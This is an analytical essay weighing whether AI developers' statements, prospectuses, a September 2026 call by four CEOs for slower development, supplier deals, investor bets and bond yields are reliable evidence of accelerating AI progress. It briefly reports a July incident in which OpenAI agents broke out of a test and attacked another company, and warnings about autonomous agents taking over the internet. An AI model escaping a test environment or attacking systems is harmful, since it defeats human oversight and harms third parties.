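Outsiders may have a reason to correct the bias that developers share. Investors can bet against a listed company much more easily than a private one, by selling its shares short, so stock market listings should give more people a reason to look for bad news. But short sellers can't see unreleased models either.

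### Cases where developers contradicted one another

Developers do challenge one another's boasts. In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat an OpenAI model on a mathematics test. OpenAI employees pointed out that the chart left out a higher score their model had achieved when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that GPT-5 had only found solutions that others had already published. Hassabis called the announcement "embarrassing", and Weil deleted the post.

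Both corrections were useful, but neither challenged the industry's forecast. A year after the Erdős episode, OpenAI released the manuscripts with solutions to hundreds of open problems, so anyone who took that correction as evidence of slow progress would have been badly wrong.

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had surprised investors with a cheap and capable model, is an even clearer example. Amodei replied that the model was roughly what he would have expected from the industry's steadily falling costs. He played down a rival's achievement by affirming the trend that all developers promote.

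Some people at AI companies have disputed the industry's own claims, which the theory suggests should be rare. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had levelled off. He had recently left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which was looking for a different approach. The same week, amid several reports of a slowdown, Altman posted that "there is no wall".

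Hassabis said in September 2025 that it was "nonsense" to describe existing systems as PhD-level intelligences, as some competitors did. LeCun spent years at Meta arguing that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Google and Meta earn large advertising profits, so Hassabis and LeCun depended less on new investors than Altman and Amodei did. That fits the theory, although Zuckerberg's letter shows that a company with such profits can still promote superintelligence.

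LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. He now gains if investors doubt that language models are enough. His earlier dissent was more impressive, because his employer was spending billions on the technology he was criticising.

### Essays and the prospectus

Legal liability could restrain exaggeration even when rivals have no reason to, but US law limits that liability for listed companies' forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a revenue projection, if the company attached meaningful warnings or if the investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false.

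Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue over an important false or misleading claim in the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law is therefore stricter about a prospectus than about a chief executive's blog post.

The check is still far from complete. No regulator vouches for a prospectus in advance, as stated on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Courts dismiss many claims over vaguely optimistic statements, which they call puffery, and rarely find a forecast misleading if it comes with specific warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can still mislead if the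 company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion.

Anthropic's prospectus, written under these rules, is more cautious than Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the prospectus as saying that the company believes AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The hope is almost as grand, but the sentence gives no deadline and begins with "we believe".

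Anthropic's filing also describes the danger more vaguely. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares it with Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The filing says increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", but that passage gives no date. Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down a good deal to sound like a normal business.

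Other readers found the same document alarming. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of such offerings. They ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also reports Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Both reactions make sense, because the warnings are extreme compared with other prospectuses but mild compared with Amodei's estimate.

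The prospectus also contains claims about the capability trend, some of them in the risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned there that it might not notice a major acceleration in its development until afterwards. This is weak evidence that progress will accelerate, because securities law biases risk factors towards mentioning too much. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, but hardly ever over one that it mentioned and that never happened, so a cautious lawyer would include the warning whether or not acceleration was likely.

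Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is stronger evidence that its leaders believe what they write in their essays, because they have based the company's strategy on it.

Statements about the present are the most useful evidence. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models produce "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. If that were false, shareholders could sue without proving intent. Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as the main cause of the recent acceleration. The statement therefore supports a premise of his forecast, but it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research.

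Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the prospectus back to railway manias and complains that Anthropic's covers the risks to investors but has little on the risks to everyone else. This also limits its use as evidence, because a prospectus protects people who might lose money on shares, and a forecast that misled only politicians or the public would not give shareholders a claim.

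### What a motive proves

People suspected that money distorts AI forecasts long before these sums were involved. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* that funding, politics and the treatment of critics all push people towards predicting AGI too soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed the project with a huge research programme, but it did not produce a simulated brain.

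Taylor also described how the fear of falling behind can raise money. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project, an expensive attempt to build AI with a new kind of computer, and people in other countries used it to argue for more AI spending there. The project was a disappointment. She noted that by 2019, 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years.

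The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, or about the biases of Democrats or Republicans. Finding a motive is not evidence about whether a claim is true if a critic could have found one either way. Alexander added that most people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits. Another commenter pointed out that researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier hype, had good reason to sound cautious.

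Taylor answered that she could not have made an equally good case for the opposite bias without lying. A court can still decide a case even though both sides can always say something, because one side may have the better evidence. Someone else observed that nonprofits and universities also have a motive, because a dangerous new technology makes their advice more valuable.

Alexander was right that a motive alone doesn't settle whether a prediction is true, but motives differ in strength. A researcher who would be mildly embarrassed by a failed prediction is under much less pressure than a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars. Even a strong motive can at most make a speaker's testimony worthless as evidence, which is no reason to think fast progress less likely than it seemed before hearing that testimony.

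The years since 2019 show that biased speakers can be right. A listener who had assumed the opposite of whatever they predicted would have been badly wrong. In a comment on Taylor's essay six years later, one participant admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people were underrating AI.

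### Statements against interest

If a motive to make a claim weakens testimony, a statement against the speaker's interest should be stronger evidence, because people are less likely to say something untrue that harms them. American courts use the same idea. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but when the original speaker is unavailable to testify, they may admit a statement that was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true.

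Anthropic's warnings about AI can look like statements against its own interest. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to go public. Days later, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reported that the company also told investors its position on safety could bring heightened scrutiny or disproportionate regulation.

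But the same warning can lose a developer support in Washington and impress investors on Wall Street. Bloomberg noted that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", on the reasoning that a product that might threaten civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, similarly argues that enthusiasm for AI and warnings about extinction both support an image of AI as supremely capable. A listener therefore has to estimate the warning's net effect on the developer, which is much harder than noticing one obvious disadvantage.

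Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if global competitors agreed and someone could enforce it. A company that expects its competitors to refuse can safely offer to stop if they all stop too. An unconditional pause would be far more convincing, since the company would lose business straight away.

A statement can also go against the speaker's interest on one question and serve it on another. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents may discourage customers and invite regulation, which makes it more believable as a statement about danger. But the warning assumes fast progress, which investors like to hear about, so it deserves little extra credit as evidence about the capability trend. OpenAI's unflattering figures for its models' work on real tasks deserve more.

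Even when a speaker really sacrifices something to make a claim, that shows only that they believe it. LeCun criticised language models while Meta employed him, and he evidently meant it, but the trend METR measured continued.

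## What did the rivals' call to slow down in September 2026 show?

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of four competing developers came out in favour of slower AI development. They agreed mainly about what to do, and much less clearly about how fast AI was improving. Their agreement still looked like strong evidence that something dramatic was happening inside their companies, because they had feuded for years and slowing down seemed likely to cost them money.

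### How the call came about

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, in case people needed them, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several senior people at Google.

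Employees who signed endorsed only a weak claim about the trend, because the text covers only what the companies believed and a "real risk" of acceleration. The 1,171 signatures also shouldn't be counted as separate judgements, because everyone signed the same text. Some of the 76 personal comments are more informative. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years of working on capability evaluations. His surprise is better evidence of acceleration than a signature because he measures AI models for a living, but colleagues who weren't surprised had less reason to comment.

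Public alarm grew in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Coxon warned AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic's head of alignment science echoed the claim. With elections less than two months away, members of Congress began to demand action.

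Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Saturday morning and gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the recent acceleration, which he attributed mainly to AI building AI. The other was a security incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. He wanted companies to keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. The first step would be to let outside evaluators work inside each company, the next would be limits agreed among democratic countries, and the last would be a global agreement.

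Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times and words of the three endorsements that followed.

| Eastern time | Leader | Words | About the trend | About what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei (Anthropic) | AI is advancing "drastically faster" | progress has sped up since roughly the summer | slow the pace of improvement |
| 11 a.m. | Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right" | agrees by implication | agrees by implication |
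| 12:30 p.m. | Altman (OpenAI) | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | nothing | slow the pace |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | the essay "points towards the right path forward" | nothing directly | right direction, details still to settle |

Only Amodei made an explicit claim about the trend. Elon Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, accepted that claim along with the rest of a 3,800-word essay. Altman and Hassabis endorsed the proposal. Someone who thought AI was improving at the same rate as in 2025 could also have endorsed it, because the July incident was reason enough to want more time for safety work.

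### One essay and three replies

Nine hours gave the three men time to decide whether to support Amodei, but hardly enough to check his claim thoroughly against their own companies' data. Their endorsements must therefore reflect either what they already thought or how they wanted to respond to him. Each could also see any replies posted before his own, so earlier replies could have influenced later ones.

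As a hypothetical example, suppose a listener starts with a 50% chance that progress had sped up since the summer and gives Amodei's essay a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 75%. If the other three leaders had each reported a separate finding of the same quality, the combined ratio would be 81 and the probability almost 99%. But suppose that, given the July incident and the mood in Congress, each of them had a 90% chance of endorsing the essay if progress had sped up and a 75% chance if it hadn't. Each endorsement then has a ratio of only 1.2, and all three together raise the probability from 75% to 84%, even assuming the leaders didn't influence one another.

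The timing could also have an explanation other than copying. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A leader in that position might privately favour a slowdown for months and say so only after a rival had. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, saying it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

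If this explanation is right, the endorsements were sincere and the leaders held their views before Saturday. That would make the call better evidence that they wanted a slowdown. The call would still be weak evidence of the trend, since each of them might have wanted a slowdown because of danger, competition or public anger.

Musk's endorsement was the most surprising of the three because, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. But he had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He also had a business reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk's post offered no evidence from xAI's own models.

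### What the companies had found before the essay

Anything a company measured or announced before 12 September can't be a reaction to Amodei's essay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published a lot by then.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, combined public benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, with internal figures. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in the second quarter of the year a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

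These figures are good evidence that AI was speeding up parts of Anthropic's work by the spring. They can't confirm that progress became drastically faster in the summer, because Anthropic collected them before then. Amodei had already written in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace", so he would probably have described progress as very fast in September whether or not it had recently sped up.

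OpenAI's evidence is closer to the right date. On 6 September the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of effort by AI agents for every day of human work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output, but the company measured effort, and an agent can spend three days on an idea that fails.

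The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that he expected the current speed of progress to continue until AI could improve itself. He based this on "internal results" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Because he wrote six days before Amodei's essay and relied on evidence that Anthropic presumably couldn't see, his statement was the most independent support for Amodei's view from any rival that month. However, he was predicting that the pace would last rather than reporting that it had recently jumped.

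Before the essay appeared, Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. He gave the interview on the Friday, and Fortune released it on Saturday. Unless he knew what Amodei was about to publish, he had reached at least part of his position separately. But he was talking about safety, and Pachocki had already presented OpenAI's evidence on speed.

Only two companies had contributed measurements, but a listener could easily count four or five warnings, and so count the same evidence more than once. Amodei's essay links to Pachocki's as a sign that AI has started to improve itself across the industry. Altman, who runs the company where Pachocki works, then endorsed Amodei's essay. Both Pachocki and Amodei had also signed the July statement.

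Even those two sets of measurements may share a bias. Lines of code, experiments and agent-workdays all measure activity, which can grow much faster than knowledge. Anthropic called its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its figures, because research has many other bottlenecks. Pachocki added that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than the rest. These admissions make the companies more believable, but they also mean that agreement between the companies doesn't rule out the error both warned about.

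The other two developers added less evidence. Google employees commented on the speed of progress in July, and one of them, Stephanie Chan, counted Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. That suggests his endorsement wasn't a sudden change of position. But his support isn't a measurement of Google's models, and he offered none on 12 September.

METR found in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This finding was a much better check on Amodei's claim than any of the endorsements, because METR had seen the company's internal evidence and the three rivals presumably hadn't.

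### What the call cost

Posting on X requires no sacrifice, and none of the three endorsements committed a company to delay any particular model. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the developers hadn't announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he told Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

OpenAI had made a larger sacrifice in August, when Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The delay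 is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, though it was short, since the company began releasing Astra within days of that announcement.

Astra's rating is evidence that AI had become very capable at hacking, but one model's rating doesn't show how fast models are improving. To measure that speed, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with earlier models on the same tests.

OpenAI's delayed share offering looks like a larger sacrifice. The company needs enormous sums for computing power, and it gave up one of the best ways to raise them, at least until 2027. If Altman had wanted only to excite investors, it would have made more sense to sell them shares while they were excited. But he postponed the offering without cancelling it, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. September was also an awkward month to sell shares, because politicians were alarmed about AI and the company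 was still explaining what its agents had done. A cautious chief executive might have waited even without any new safety concern. The reason Altman gave was the amount of safety work left to do, so the delay is evidence about his view of the danger much more than about the capability trend.

Stock markets reacted on Monday 14 September. That morning, Nvidia fell more than 3%, the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell fell between 5% and 6%, and an index of semiconductor shares lost almost 6%. Alphabet, which owns Google, rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Luria told Roytburg that if progress slows, the companies that build data centres can stop building, keep earning from the ones they have and save a lot of money, while the companies that sell them chips lose those orders.

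The split suggests that investors took the possibility of a slowdown seriously. It is weak evidence even of that, because oil had climbed above $108 a barrel and US government bond yields had touched 5% the same day, and it doesn't show whether the leaders were sincere. It weakens the idea that all four leaders were making a sacrifice. Hassabis endorsed a policy that, on Luria's reasoning, could increase cash flow at his employer, Alphabet, whose shares were up slightly by midday on Monday. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so the call's effect on their value couldn't be observed.

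Anthropic went public two months later, on 19 November, in an offering of about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever. The call for a slowdown evidently hadn't deterred investors. But the weight of a statement against interest depends on what the speaker expected to lose by making it, and in September Amodei couldn't be sure how investors would react. He had some reason for confidence, since Anthropic had already urged an industry-wide pause in June (Fortune, 2026) and had kept preparing to go public.

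The offering doesn't show that the essay was a sales pitch either. Anthropic had filed its first draft for the offering in June, before the speed-up that Amodei described. A company would also need the money if it sincerely feared its technology but thought staying at the frontier was safer than leaving the field to others.

### Whether it was a plot

Many people suspected a plot anyway. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) separates three versions of the suspicion. The first is that the companies are advertising, which is the "doom marketing" charge again. The second is that they want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which a few large companies persuade governments that only they can handle such a dangerous product safely.

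From the first day, prominent critics suspected that the call was a bid for regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

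The three versions affect the evidence for the trend differently. If the companies are advertising, they would predict rapid progress whether or not it was happening, so their claims about speed are weak evidence. If they want to capture regulators or distract the public, they mainly need people to believe that AI is dangerous, and they could encourage that belief while reporting the speed of progress honestly.

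Alexander thought that all three stories were clearly false. He argued first that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10% or higher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who didn't work for a big AI company, also began campaigning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

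This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks companies invented the danger to make money. It falls short of a comparison because Alexander gives no matching survey of company employees, and people who resign in protest are among the most worried. The survey is also too old to show whether progress sped up in the summer of 2026. And academics can share the developers' fears without sharing their forecasts, which many of them had dismissed in early 2025.

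Alexander's second argument was that the leaders were worried long before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he hoped rival organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies. His 2026 plan includes a step in which companies coordinate, which is recognisably the same idea.

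That history makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. But someone who has expected dangerous AI since 2013 may also be quick to see acceleration in ambiguous data. The argument also applies better to Amodei than to the other endorsements. When Amodei's adviser proposed the coalition, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

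Finally, Alexander argued that such plots would be incredibly stupid. His argument has some merit, because a company that tells politicians its product might kill everyone can't control what they do next. By September Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and a ban would defeat the purpose of an advertising campaign.

However, Berkowitz suggested a more ordinary motive. Once the public and Congress were alarmed, publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Endorsing a moderate slowdown that Saturday would then have been quite shrewd. This motive requires no conspiracy or insincerity, and it fits the timing of the endorsements better than advertising does. It also applies to all four companies, so their rivalry doesn't rule it out.

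Amodei's change of mind may be the best evidence about the trend in this argument. He wrote in September that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. As recently as January 2026, he thought a substantial slowdown was unworkable because authoritarian countries would carry on. His fears were much older, so they can't explain why he called for a slowdown in 2026. Faster progress could explain it, and he named it as his first reason. But the July incident, the public alarm and his company's approaching share offering all came within the same few months, and any of them may also have influenced him.

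## Do suppliers, investors and practitioners add separate evidence?

Agreement among the developers would be easier to trust if people outside those companies had reached the same conclusion on their own. Chipmakers, shareholders and programmers mostly describe AI as improving fast, and so do the developers' own employees. Each group knows things that a chief executive may not, but some of what they report came from a developer's forecast.

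### From a forecast to a record order

Suppose a developer predicts that its models will soon do far more work, uses that prediction to raise money, and orders chips. The chipmaker includes the order in the sales forecast it gives shareholders. A newspaper then reports record demand for AI chips, and readers take this as confirmation of the prediction. The chipmaker may have checked that its customer can pay, but it probably hasn't checked whether the models will improve, so it is close to what Goldman calls a blind follower.

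Orders also tend to grow as they pass along the supply chain. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, which it rents to developers, and buys enough each year to cover expected growth. If the developers persuade it to expect demand to grow by 40% instead of 20%, its order doubles from 20,000 chips to 40,000. The chipmaker has machines that can make 20,000 chips a year, and it normally replaces a tenth of them annually. It now needs a second set as well, so its order for machines is eleven times the usual size.

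| | Old forecast | New forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the developers will use next year | 120,000 | 140,000 | 17% |
| Chips the cloud company orders | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100% |
| Machines the chipmaker orders, by the number of chips they can make a year | 2,000 | 22,000 | 1,000% |

Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect. Managers at Procter & Gamble noticed it in orders for nappies, which swung widely although babies used them at a steady rate. In the chip example, someone who saw only the machine-maker's sales would think something extraordinary had happened to AI, when the developers had only raised one forecast.

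Shortages add a further distortion called double ordering. Suppose three developers need 30,000 chips each, but the chipmaker has only 60,000 and shares them out in proportion to orders. If all three order what they need, each gets 20,000. If one of them orders 60,000 instead, it gets 30,000 and the others get 15,000 each. The others therefore order 60,000 too. Each developer then gets 20,000 again, but orders now total 180,000 chips when the developers need only 90,000. Once the chipmaker can fill every order, its customers cancel the excess, as many buyers of network equipment did when the telecom boom ended.

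Customers are much less likely to inflate orders that they can't cancel, such as agreements with minimum payments, which Anthropic has accepted. But even a firm order shows only what the customer expects. Cloud companies' records of how heavily customers use their rented chips are better evidence, because a developer with no work for its chips would leave them idle.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

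Some suppliers have also invested in the developers that buy from them.

| Date | Supplier and investment | Developer | What the developer planned to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia, up to $100 billion | OpenAI | at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| November 2025 | Nvidia, up to $10 billion; Microsoft, up to $5 billion | Anthropic | $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips |
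| February 2026 | Amazon, up to $50 billion; Nvidia, $30 billion | OpenAI | more computing from both |

The first of these was only a letter of intent. In a reverse arrangement in October 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing as OpenAI bought its chips. This gave OpenAI a financial interest in AMD's share price as well as its own.

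The size of investments like these can overstate how strongly suppliers believe the developers' forecasts, because a supplier may be risking much less than it invests. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If those chips cost $2.5 billion to make, the chipmaker has given up $2.5 billion and received shares priced at $10 billion. It breaks even if the shares keep a quarter of their value. It can also report $10 billion of sales, which look like demand from an independent customer.

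During a shortage, the chipmaker gives up about $10 billion, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash. The discount is largest when other buyers are scarce, which is also when evidence of real demand would be most useful. A memory company that builds a factory with its own money, and has no say in who places the orders, provides better evidence. But the company is still betting on future orders, which can depend on the same forecasts.

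### Nvidia against the slowdown

Suppliers can disagree with their customers. On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for slower development, he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a conference in San Francisco. Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. He thought companies should hold back products until they knew the products were safe, without asking the government to intervene. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reported the same view from an interview that week.

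In August, Huang told AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. In the later CBS interview, he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

He disagreed with the developers much more about danger and policy than about capability. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that at another summit that week he called Amodei's forecasts unscientific, though he thought the essay's points about safety deserved attention. When the hosts asked whether AGI had arrived, he said he thought it had. He argued that a self-driving car needs only to drive, not to make him an omelette, which is a generous standard for AGI.

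Huang's willingness to contradict developers bluntly about danger does little to make his agreement with them about progress more credible, because selling more chips is a sufficient motive for both positions. Nvidia gains if customers believe that AI is already very capable, and it loses orders if they slow down. Suppliers' interests therefore differ from developers' on a slowdown but coincide with them on the capability trend. A chipmaker's warning about disappointing models, made while its customers were still ordering, would be much more informative.

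Microsoft took a different side. It sells computing to developers, but it also owns shares in them and trains its own models. Slashdot cites an internal memo in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed wider outside testing and warned that companies must take time to make AI safe.

### What a share purchase reveals

Investors can lose money if they are wrong, so their decisions should be better evidence than cheap talk. But a purchase reveals less about their beliefs than it seems to. Suppose an investor expects a developer's shares to triple if AI keeps improving fast and to lose 80% of their value if it doesn't. For a probability *p* of fast progress, each dollar invested should become:

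3*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

This exceeds one dollar whenever *p* is above 29%. An investor who thought fast progress only 40% likely, and so expected the developer's forecast to be wrong, would still expect a return of 32%. Someone else could be certain of fast progress and still refuse to buy, because competition might drive the price of AI too low for any developer to make much profit.

Investors who plan to sell within a year need to predict what other investors will believe by then, and they don't need their own view about AI. A developer's optimistic essay can therefore be a good reason to buy, even for an investor who thinks the essay is wrong.

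Investors can also bet that AI will disappoint, which developers almost never do. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed the September call as "self-serving". According to Slashdot, he repeated the "doom marketing" charge and added that talk of a slowdown could hide growth that was already weakening. Burry is not a neutral observer, since he disclosed bets against Nvidia in 2025. But his incentives have at times opposed the developers', so by Krishna and Morgan's reasoning he is more useful to a listener than another optimist would be.

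### Reading AI progress in bond yields

Government bonds offer a way round the question of which AI company will profit. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected very powerful AI soon, long-term interest rates after inflation would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders would therefore demand more interest. In the simplest version of the economic model behind this argument, the real interest rate is:

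*r* = *d* + *γg*

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. The term *d* combines ordinary impatience with the annual chance that money will stop mattering, because of extinction or complete abundance. With *γ* at 2, expecting growth of 5% instead of 2% would raise the real interest rate by six percentage points. Adding one percentage point to the annual chance of extinction would raise the rate by one point.

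Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that by August 2026 inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies had risen to their highest in more than a decade. This rise may not mean that investors had adopted the developers' view, although Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank came close to that reading when he suggested that rising yields might reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

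Other explanations for higher yields don't involve any belief about future AI. Robertson pointed to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments, and Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also emphasised borrowing by technology companies. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blamed government deficits. He reasoned that if AI spending had pushed yields up, they should have dropped when AI shares fell in early November, but they barely moved. However, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that yields had tumbled during a sharp fall in AI shares in October, as frightened investors bought safe assets. Yields responded differently to two similar shocks a few weeks apart, so neither episode settles whether AI spending had pushed them up.

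In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tried to isolate AI's effect by studying US bond yields around the release of new models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI earlier.

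To see whether chance could explain this, the economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. After correcting for the many bonds they had examined, a pattern this strong would appear about 4% of the time if releases had no effect, using a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time using a window of 30. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence of an effect.

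The more serious difficulty is that yields fell. By the formula, lower yields mean slower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because they set *γ* at 2. If this formula explains the fall, investors responded to news of faster AI progress by expecting slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

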